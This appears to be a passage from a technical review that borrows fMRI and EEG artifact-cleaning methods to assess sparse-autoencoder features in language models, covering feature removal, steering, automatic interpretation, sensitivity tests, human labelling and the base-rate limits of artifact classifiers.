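In *Multi‐Metric Approach for the Comparison of Denoising Techniques for Resting‐State fMRI*, cleaning with AROMA weakened the correlations within known brain networks, even with soft regression. This could reflect a loss of neural signal, but AROMA may also have removed more shared noise, so the result doesn't show how much neural signal was lost. The best overall score went to a much simpler method that regresses out the average signals of the whole brain, the white matter and the cerebrospinal fluid.

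### Distorted effects in EEG

To clean an EEG recording, researchers usually multiply an artifact component's time course by its scalp map and subtract the result from every electrode. In principle, this removes brain activity only if some of that activity is in the component's time course. *Improving TMS EEG Signal Quality for Closed-Loop Neuro Stimulation via Source-Domain Denoising* (2026) instead describes the removal as projecting the data at right angles to the artifact's pattern, which would remove any brain activity with an overlapping scalp map. Separation is rarely perfect, however, so the paper's advice to remove only components that are almost entirely artifact applies to subtraction as well.

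Bailey, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *EEG is better when cleaning effectively targets artifacts*, tested how removing eye components affects brain responses. They used recordings from 63 people who either pressed a button or withheld the press, and 40 people who judged pairs of words. They selected trials with no blink within 400 milliseconds of the response of interest and no large signal from the eye components. Removing the eye components should have left the brain responses in these trials unchanged, but it removed neural signal and sometimes made the difference between two experimental conditions larger.

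Uneven signal loss can enlarge an effect. Suppose an electrode records a response of 4 microvolts in one condition and 3 in the other, and the eye component contains 1 microvolt of the weaker response. Subtracting the component leaves 4 and 2, which doubles the difference. Bailey and colleagues also found inflated connectivity and errors in locating the brain activity. These problems affected all the component-based methods they tried, and a regression method that uses no components didn't solve them.

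Bailey and colleagues' alternative corrects eye components only around eye movements and removes only the frequencies above 15 Hz from muscle components. It leaves other artifact components in place because they have no signature precise enough to target. It reduced the distortions while still cleaning the recordings effectively. Bailey and colleagues were evaluating their own method, but the blink-free trials are a fair test because the correct result is known from the uncleaned data.

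The finding shows that a larger task effect after cleaning is not enough to rule out signal loss. Researchers often take such an effect as evidence that a method preserved neural signal, as in the tests of AROMA and multi-echo ICA. Bailey and colleagues studied only EEG, so their results don't show that the effects in those fMRI tests were inflated.

### Subtracting a feature or projecting out its direction

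Removing a component from a brain scan changes the data but not the brain that produced them, so it cannot show how an intervention would affect the brain. In a language model, researchers can alter an activation partway through the calculation and let the later layers continue from the altered value. Any change in the output is then an effect of the intervention.

If feature i has strength zᵢ and a decoder vector dᵢ of length 1, two ways to remove it from an activation x are

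- subtraction: x′ = x − zᵢdᵢ
- projection: x′ = x − (dᵢ·x)dᵢ

Subtraction removes only the feature's own contribution, so it changes nothing when the feature is inactive. Projection removes everything along the feature's decoder vector, including contributions from other features.

Suppose feature i is inactive and the activation is another vector f, which has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5 to dᵢ. Subtraction leaves f unchanged, while projection leaves f − 0.5dᵢ, which has a squared length of 0.75, a loss of 25%. The arithmetic is the same as in full regression, because the correlation between two time courses is the cosine of the angle between them once each has a mean of zero.

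Subtraction resembles soft regression and has the same weakness, because it is only as accurate as the SAE's division of the activation into features. Subtracting Chanin and colleagues' "short" feature also removes "starts with S", because the feature had absorbed it. Projection instead tests whether the model depends on anything at all along a direction. Sun and colleagues used it to remove the subspace of dense features.

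### Removing single-token features

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest kind of feature, one that responds to a single word and its variants. For the removal tests, they chose features whose decoder vectors pointed clearly towards one token's embedding. They subtracted each feature wherever it was active in 4,096 passages of 128 tokens and measured the change in the model's score for the feature's token. For each feature, they randomly chose a control feature of similar activation strength from the same SAE.

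Removal lowered the token's score significantly more for the features than for the controls in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE. This is partly to be expected, since subtracting a vector that points towards a token tends to lower that token's score. Cho and colleagues therefore added a comparison with controls whose vectors were equally well aligned with a token, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases.

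The effects were often small. For features of ordinary nouns, which made up about half of all features, removal changed the score by an average of −0.06, and in only 13% of cases by more than 0.1. For features of numbers, the average change was −0.52, and 58% of cases exceeded 0.1. The score measures how strongly the model predicts the feature's own token as the next one. Since words seldom follow themselves, a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model's predictions are worse.

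In the Gemma models, removing a feature from a late layer usually had a much larger direct effect on the token's score than removing one from an early layer, but the early removal disrupted the layers that followed 4–16 times as much. Someone who measured only the token's score could therefore underrate an early feature.

Cho and colleagues also checked whether the token still ranked close to its original position after the removal. They applied the model's final scoring step to the rest of the activation at the same layer and counted the features whose token stayed within twice its original rank. For LlamaScope, a public set of SAEs for Llama models, 96–98% of features passed. For most of the SAEs on Gemma models, 62–71% did. They call this "recovery", but the test is applied before any later layer could compensate for the removal. A high percentage therefore means that the rest of the activation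 already contained the same information.

They attribute the gap to how the SAEs were trained. However, they tested LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model, and the other large sets only on Gemma, so differences between the language models could explain the gap. Comparisons within the Gemma models are more informative. Across 627 pairs of features for the same token, those from BatchTopK SAEs had larger effects on later layers than those from Gemma Scope. So a small effect from removing one feature may reflect the SAE more than the model's use of the word.

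### Predicting the effect from the weights

A removal test is more convincing if the researcher predicts the result beforehand. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) derive predictions from the weights without running any text through the model. They rescale a feature's decoder vector as the model would before its final step, then multiply it by the output matrix. This gives every token a score for how much the feature should promote it. Multiplying the encoder vector by the token embeddings shows which input tokens should activate the feature.

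A feature counts as semantic here if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and its scores are concentrated on few tokens. About a quarter of the features in SAEs for Gemma-2 met this definition based on their output scores. A language model's blind judgments of the token lists agreed well with this classification (average kappa of 0.83).

Liu and Deng then removed 100 semantic features per layer from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on the text that activated it most. They compared each removal with that of a non-semantic feature active at the same position. In 88–100% of pairs, removing the semantic feature changed the score of its predicted token more. The median change was 0.8–7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02–0.13 for the non-semantic features.

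The remaining features can still matter to the model even if they have no recognisable link to any word, because the next layer's attention heads, which move information between tokens, also use the features' output. Liu and Deng used the heads' weights to find features that should concentrate a token's attention on a few others, and features that should attract attention. Removing features in the first group changed the predicted attention pattern more than removing comparison features did, by a median factor of at least 43. For the second group, the factor was at least 9.

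The comparison probably exaggerates these factors. Liu and Deng matched the features on decoder vector length, but the tested feature was at its strongest on the chosen text, while the comparison feature only had to be active there. Subtracting a feature removes its vector multiplied by its strength, so part of the gap may come from the difference in strength.

### Steering across a range of strengths

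Steering adds a multiple of a decoder vector to the activations, x′ = x + cdᵢ, whether or not the feature is active. A negative c subtracts along the feature's direction, but this differs from removing the feature because it can subtract far more than the feature contributes.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that researchers usually check a label at one steering strength and miss what happens at others. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, seemed to represent disclaimers such as "as an AI". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its own nature contained a disclaimer. That share fell to 34.4% at a steering strength of c = 500 and to zero at c = 1,000, although a positive c should have kept it high if the label described the feature's effect. At c = 500, the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative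 philosopher.

Much of that text was broken. At c = 500, only 12 of the 96 answers were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A standard check for degenerate text flagged none of the steered answers. The clearer example is from Gemma-2-2B, where steering a similar feature to c = −200 reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%. The share of answers written mainly as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, and 88.9% of the answers were intact. The label fitted the texts that activated the feature, but it would not have led a reader to expect the switch to "we".

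The researchers also pushed against three Qwen features together, including the disclaimer feature. On requests such as a recipe for tomato soup, the model sometimes kept the format of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes. They compared this with other ways of disturbing the activations by a similar amount:

| Direction of steering | Strength (c) | Outputs with placeholder codes |
|---|---|---|
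| The three features together | −500 | 7 of 72 |
| One of the three alone | −1,000 | 1 of 90 |
| 50 random directions, one at a time | −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three features | −500 | 0 of 360 |

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features are individually replaceable but jointly necessary for meaningful content. Their controls make it unlikely that the size of the disturbance alone produced the codes. But the controls don't show that the features are jointly necessary, because the experiment never set those features to zero. The combined change had a length of about 955, while the model's activations had an average length of about 840 in the text it generated. A change larger than the activation itself can put the model in a state that no ordinary text produces.

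The evidence for a special kind of damage is also weak. Four of the seven cases came from 12 attempts at one recipe, and the check looked for particular codes. The other sets of three features damaged the text in different ways, and 8–54% of their output failed the standard check, compared with 4% for the original three.

### From an effect to a conclusion

A model may use the information in a feature even if removing that feature has little effect. Suppose a later layer needs a signal of at least 1 to recognise a word, and two features each supply 1. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both prevents recognition. Testing features one at a time would therefore make both look irrelevant. Removing groups of features can reveal this redundancy, provided the researcher compares the effect with that of removing matched groups of other features.

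A large effect is hard to interpret if the intervention takes the activation outside its normal range. Steering is the obvious example, but zeroing a feature that is active on nearly every token can do the same. Researchers can measure how much damage comes from size alone by using random directions of the same length. In the Qwen experiment, random directions reduced the variety of words to 65% of normal, as did steering a single feature, so a drop in text quality would not have been evidence about that feature. A specific change that the researcher predicted from the weights is much better evidence.

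Removing a feature can have a well-controlled effect even if the feature doesn't match a single source. If a feature's vector is a mixture with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a direction the model uses, subtracting one unit of it also removes 0.6 units along that direction. Hedged and absorbed features can therefore pass a removal test because of the real directions they contain.

The size of the effect also doesn't show whether a source is wanted or unwanted. Removing a head-motion component can change a scan more than removing any brain network, because the head moved a lot, and a language model may depend just as heavily on one of its position features.

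## Applying the labelling and classification methods to dictionary features

To train a program like FIX on dictionary features, researchers would need several hundred features that people have labelled as genuine or artifact. No such collection seems to exist. SAE researchers rely instead on automatic interpretation, which gives each feature a description and a score but doesn't separate genuine features from artifacts.

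### How automatic interpretation works

Gerasimov and colleagues used the version in SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests. It has five steps:

1. Run the language model on about 2 million tokens of text and record where the feature is active.
2. Choose 15 passages for writing the description. Ten contain the feature's strongest activations, and the other five come from a random draw that favours strong activations.
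3. Have another language model write a short description of what these passages share, such as "words related to peace and calmness".
4. Choose separate passages for the test, some in which the feature is active and some at random.
5. Give a language model the description and the test passages, and have it predict which passages activate the feature.

The score is the share of correct predictions, so it depends on the mix of test passages, and a score of 0.8 can be little better, or even worse, than giving the same answer every time. Gerasimov and colleagues list 12 passages chosen because they activate the feature and two random ones. If the random passages are inactive, answering "active" every time would score 12/14, or 0.86. Their standard SAE averaged 0.818, so either the descriptions did worse than that or two of the counts in the paper are swapped. In the second case, with ten random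 passages and four active ones, answering "inactive" every time would score 0.71.

This kind of scoring is called detection. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes two alternatives. In fuzzing, the language model judges whether the feature is active on a highlighted token. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the feature activates on a token, which takes more computing and a more capable model.

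### What the descriptions miss

Two thirds of the passages used to write a description contain the feature's strongest activations, which are the easiest to interpret. Paulo and Belrose tested whether weaker activations look the same as strong ones. They gave a language model five passages that all activated one feature, four from the strongest tenth of its activations and one from the weakest. The model picked out the weak passage 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A description drawn mainly from the strongest activations may therefore fit the weaker ones poorly. With four weak passages and one strong one, the model picked out the strong passage only about 13% of the time, worse than guessing, perhaps because that passage fitted the shared theme best.

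One remedy is to test each description on new text. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes passages that should activate the feature and near misses that should not. The agent revises the description for up to ten rounds, aiming for correct predictions on at least 80% of each group. On 100 features from Gemma Scope, its combined score was 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent. The agent selects its best round using the same measures, which probably inflates its score. It also used about 758,000 tokens per feature, so a dictionary of 16,384 features would take roughly 12 billion.

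A description can be correct about what activates a feature without describing the feature's effect on the output. Liu, Li and colleagues compared the two for 215 features with well-supported descriptions of both, and the meanings differed in 70.7% of cases. For example, one feature activates on "tourism" and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu. In 7% of cases they found no connection, as with a feature that activates on "progress" and promotes British words such as "whilst".

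The 70.7% depends on how strictly one defines "the same meaning". The researchers counted a feature as different if it activates on legal citations but promotes words such as "statutes", although many people would label both "law".

### Feature sensitivity

A feature may also be inactive on much of the text that fits its description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define sensitivity as the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to its activating examples. If a "harmful requests" feature has low sensitivity, studying it shows how the model handles some harmful requests but not harmful requests in general.

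The researchers collected 15 activating snippets for each feature and had GPT-4.1-mini write 10 similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. The researchers left the feature's description out of the prompt because, in early trials, including it made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They think the descriptions were sometimes too general.

In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, 1,347 of the tested features had description scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less. Most features with high description scores therefore did well on sensitivity too, but some did not, and the correlation between the two measures was only 0.24.

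The share of features that fail could be quite different in the whole dictionary, because only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features qualified for the test. The researchers excluded rare features and those that often stopped activating when the text was cut to about 20 tokens.

Low sensitivity would mean little if GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations. To check, human raters compared new texts with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. At least one of the raters was a researcher on the study, but blinding makes this less of a concern. A more serious limit is that texts can look alike to people and still differ in something the language model responds to.

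Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, and wider dictionaries also had lower sensitivity in all seven types of SAE tested. Absorption would produce this pattern, because a wider dictionary has more specific features that can activate in place of general ones. The sensitivity test doesn't identify which feature activated instead, but it needs no labelled examples of a concept, so researchers can apply it to concepts for which an absorption test would be impractical.

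### Scoring without a description

When a description scores badly, the problem may be the feature or the description. Paulo and Belrose's intruder test avoids this ambiguity. A person or a language model sees five short passages, four that activate the feature to a similar degree and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out.

The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features from SAEs for SmolLM2, a very small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the examples came from the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven.

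Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The usual tests of descriptions had lower correlations with the human scores, 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. Some of this gap is expected because those tests involve a different task.

The intruder test shows whether the passages that activate a feature have something recognisable in common, but it doesn't show whether the language model learned that feature. For example, a feature that responds to a single word in a network with random weights, like the "trainers" feature of Heap and colleagues, should pass easily.

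### Human ratings of features

Researchers have mostly used human raters to compare types of SAE, so their studies provide little evidence on whether two people would give the same feature the same label. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raters judged 342 features as interpretable, uninterpretable or "maybe" without being told which SAE each came from, but only one person rated each feature. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two researchers rated 30 features per SAE together. They warn that a rater can be overconfident about a feature that mixes concepts or miss an abstract one.

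Figures for agreement between raters are scarce. In a study by Liu, Li and colleagues, two researchers separately rated explanations of how the input of each of 40 features relates to its output. One researcher's pass-or-fail verdicts matched a language model's for 38 features (95%) and the other's for 37 (92.5%), so the two researchers disagreed with each other on at most five.

In *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), three experts rated how well descriptions fitted the items that activated each feature, with an average kappa of only 0.36. A kappa this low can still reflect frequent agreement when most ratings are the same, and here the average rating was 3.89 out of 4. If 89% of ratings were 4 and the rest were 3, which would give that average, chance agreement would be about 80%, and a kappa of 0.36 would mean that the raters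 agreed on about 87% of cases. The study included only features with high confidence scores, so it doesn't show how well the experts would agree on doubtful ones.

Comparisons between people and language models can overstate how well they agree. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and human raters assigned nearly the same proportions of 100 features to the low-level, high-level and undiscernible categories. But two raters can use each category equally often and still disagree about many individual features.

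There appears to be no public set of human labels for SAE features comparable to FMRIB's example labels for fMRI or to EEG collections such as *EPIC*, which covers components from people with epilepsy. Pooling the existing interpretability ratings wouldn't produce one, because an artifact can be interpretable and a genuine feature can be hard to interpret. A rater would probably call a sentence-position feature interpretable, although many researchers would want to set it aside. The same rater would probably call the nullspace features that regulate a model's certainty uninterpretable, because the tokens that activate them have no obvious theme.

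### The nearest things to a feature classifier

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and used two classifiers to predict whether a feature is stable across seeds. For one, they gave GPT-5 the descriptions of 50 stable and 50 unstable features, labelled only 0 and 1. GPT-5 then classified 100 new descriptions with an accuracy of 0.88.

Half of the test descriptions came from unstable features, which are much rarer in practice. In the main GPT-2 dictionary, about 10% of features were unstable and 52% were stable. If GPT-5 were equally accurate on both groups, only 58% of the features it called unstable would actually be unstable, even before counting the 38% that fall between the groups.

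The other classifier recognises unstable features from their decoder vectors. Its F1 score was about 0.73 when "unstable" meant that a feature never reappeared, and 0.67 when it meant reappearing in at most 10% of runs. Because the classifier transfers to dictionaries trained from other seeds, researchers could collect the labels, which take many runs to produce, once and reuse them, as with FIX. But they would probably need new labels for each language model, because the entries of an activation mean different things in different models.

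These labels don't depend on anyone's judgement, which is an advantage over hand labels. However, they record stability, and a feature can be stable because training favours a mistake, as in absorption and hedging.

Artificial data can provide direct labels for whether learned features are correct. *SynthSAEBench* matches each learned feature to a true one and calculates two rates. Precision is the share of the learned feature's activations in which the true feature is present, and recall is the share of the true feature's occurrences in which the learned feature activates. Researchers could train a classifier to predict these rates from measures that are also available for real dictionaries. The classifier might transfer badly to real dictionaries, as FIX's ready-made model did to stroke patients.

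A fixed rule, closer to AROMA's approach, needs no training. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) calls a feature "fake" if it activates on more than a set share of random token sequences. This may catch features that activate on almost anything. But tokens in random sequences still have positions, so the rule could also flag genuine position features, such as one that activates on the first token. It could also miss a feature that mixes two rare concepts.

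### ICA on a language model's neurons

In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied ICA to language models, treating the outputs of the MLP layers as if they were fMRI signals. They call each output a neuron and each ICA component a functional network. From 100 texts of each type they extracted ten template networks, then looked for similar networks in 100 other texts. Two networks counted as similar if they shared more than 20% of the neurons in their union. GPT-2 had many matches, but ChatGLM3-6B, a larger model, had almost none.

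Masking the neurons in ten of GPT-2's networks, less than 2% of all its neurons, reduced its accuracy at classifying news articles from 86% to 56%. Masking a random 15% of neurons left accuracy at 85%.

The main text doesn't describe any screening of the networks for artifacts. Screening could matter because many language models have a very large activation at the first token. FastICA subtracts each neuron's average, which removes a constant offset but not a spike at one token. ICA readily extracts spikes, and the first-token spike would recur across texts.

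Masking the neurons responsible for such a spike might disable the model rather than remove a particular function. In Qwen2.5-3B, masking ten networks reduced performance to zero on five of seven tasks, far below the level expected from guessing, so the model had evidently stopped giving usable answers. Nobody has shown that first-token activations explain this. Researchers could test this by repeating the analysis without the first token and by masking random neurons with equally large outputs.

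Two follow-up papers, *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) and *FNF* (2026), use CanICA, a form of spatial ICA developed for brain imaging. *FNF* uses the networks it finds as a fingerprint to tell families of models apart. A distinctive artifact could serve that purpose as well as a genuine network, but a study of what the networks do would need to screen them for artifacts.

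### How rare artifacts affect a classifier

Even a good classifier gives poor results if the thing it looks for is rare. If p is the share of units that are artifacts, s the share of artifacts that the test catches and t the share of genuine units that it leaves alone, then

share of flags that are correct = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − t)]

In the 45 people whose scans used one protocol, each scan had an average of 70.7 components, of which 8.8 were signal. FIX caught 95.1% of the 61.9 noise components (58.9) and wrongly labelled 3.8% of the signal components (0.3) as noise, so about 99% of its noise labels were correct. FIX was less accurate on Carone and colleagues' stroke patients, but 98% of its noise labels were still correct because most of their components were noise too.

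Now suppose that 1% of the features in a dictionary of 16,384 are artifacts. This percentage is an assumption, since nobody knows the true one. A test that is 95% accurate on both classes would catch 156 of the 164 artifacts, but it would also flag 811 of the 16,220 genuine features. Only 16% of its flags would be correct. The table shows how this changes with the share of artifacts:

| Artifacts in the dictionary | Features flagged | Flags that are correct | Unflagged features that are genuine |
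|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 967 | 16% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 2,294 | 68% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 8,192 | 95% | 95% |
| 90% | 14,090 | 99.4% | 68% |

The case in the bottom row can't be ruled out. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, most types of SAE missed over 90% of the true directions. If real dictionaries are similar, nearly all the flags would be correct, but about a third of the features that passed would be artifacts. Researchers therefore need to estimate p before choosing a threshold, and they could do so by carefully labelling a random sample of features.

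If 1% of the features were artifacts, the test would still be useful for making a shortlist. A rater would have to inspect 967 features instead of 16,384, and the test would miss only eight artifacts. At the 22 seconds per component reported for fMRI, the inspection would take about six hours instead of 100, although features may well take longer to judge.

Requiring two different tests to agree would raise the share of correct flags to 78% if their errors were independent, but two tests based on the same description would probably make many of the same errors.

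Rarity also makes training data hard to collect. FIX needs hand-labelled scans from at least ten people. At 70.7 components per person, that is about 700 components, including 88 signal components, the rarer class. A random sample of 700 features would contain only about seven artifacts if p were 1%. Researchers would have to add features that look suspicious on simple statistics, then correct the classifier's probabilities because the sample would no longer be representative.

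### An illustrative labelling sheet

The sheet below adapts the checks in Griffanti and colleagues' guide to features. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it.

| Check | Evidence for keeping the feature | Evidence of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from the whole range of activation | strong and weak examples share a theme | only the strongest share a theme |
| New texts that fit the theme | most activate the feature | many do not, which suggests absorption |
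| Place in the text | varies with the content | only the first token, or a fixed distance from a boundary |
| Relation to other features | no close neighbour, or an opposite that completes it | a near-duplicate, or alignment with the SAE's bias |
| Dictionary trained with another seed | contains a close match | contains no match |
| Removal | changes the output as predicted, and more than matched controls do | has no more effect than the controls |

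The rater then chooses one of four labels:

- **Genuine:** the feature matches something the model represents, and the study is interested in it.
- **Unwanted source:** the feature matches something real that the study is not interested in, such as sentence position.
- **Fitting artifact:** several checks indicate a mixture or a product of training.
- **Unknown:** the evidence conflicts or is too weak. The feature stays in the dictionary, but no conclusion should depend on it.

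A separate field would describe both what activates the feature and what it promotes, since these often differ. Raters could then mark a feature as genuine but its description as wrong.

Imaging raters give most weight to the spatial map, but no evidence yet supports ranking the checks on features in a similar way. The nullspace pair that Sun and colleagues studied would fail the check on its examples but pass the removal check. Chanin and colleagues' "starts with S" feature would pass on its examples but fail on new texts containing "short". Its best label might be "genuine", with a note that it is incomplete. Under "innocent until proven guilty", one bad result would not be enough to call either one an artifact.

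Two raters should label the features separately, with controls mixed in. Tian and colleagues used real activating texts and texts written for unrelated features as controls, which showed that their raters could tell good matches from bad. For this sheet, features from an SAE trained on a random network would be suitable controls. If raters called many of those genuine, there would be little reason to trust their other labels.

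### Substitutes for anatomy, the motion record and echo time

The imaging checks work because they use information that ICA does not. For *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, researchers used five measures to sort 20,389 fMRI components, which is more than the number of features in many dictionaries. Three measures compared each component with the timing of the experiment, the person's physiology and head motion, respectively. The fourth used the edge of the brain, and the fifth, high-frequency content, was the only one that used the component alone.

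FIX's maps of the major veins have a fairly direct equivalent in known subspaces of activation space, such as the direction of the SAE's bias, the direction of the first-token activation or the nullspace. The overlap between a decoder vector d of length 1 and such a subspace is ‖Pd‖², where P is the projection onto the subspace. A random vector in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would overlap with a ten-dimensional subspace by 0.4% on average, so the 20% that Sun and colleagues required for encoder vectors is far above chance.

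A counterpart to grey matter is harder to find for dictionary features, because nobody knows which directions genuine features should occupy. The language model's weights may be the best substitute. Ordinary SAE training uses the activations of one layer and not the weights of later layers, so when those weights predict a feature's effect on the output, they provide independent evidence that the model can use the feature's direction. However, a mixture of two useful directions could also pass this test.

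The record of head motion is the easiest to replace when classifying dictionary features. Researchers can log each token's identity, position, distance from the last line break and source document, then compare these with the feature's activations. The log would be exact, whereas imaging software has to estimate head movement from the images. As with head motion, a correlation would not prove that the feature is an artifact, because a genuine feature for greetings will also be more active near the start of letters, where greetings occur.

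Dictionary features have no established counterpart to echo time. Varying this scanner setting helps separate BOLD from other signal changes because physics predicts how each will respond. Dictionary size might offer a similar test, because we can predict from the training loss how two faults should respond to it. As a dictionary grows, a hedged feature should lose the part of its vector that belongs to another concept, and an absorbed feature should become inactive on more of the cases it ought to cover, while a correct feature should do neither.

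Researchers could train dictionaries of several sizes and follow each feature across them. Matching the features would be the main difficulty, because a general feature can split harmlessly into several specific ones, and many features change with the random seed even when the dictionary size stays the same.
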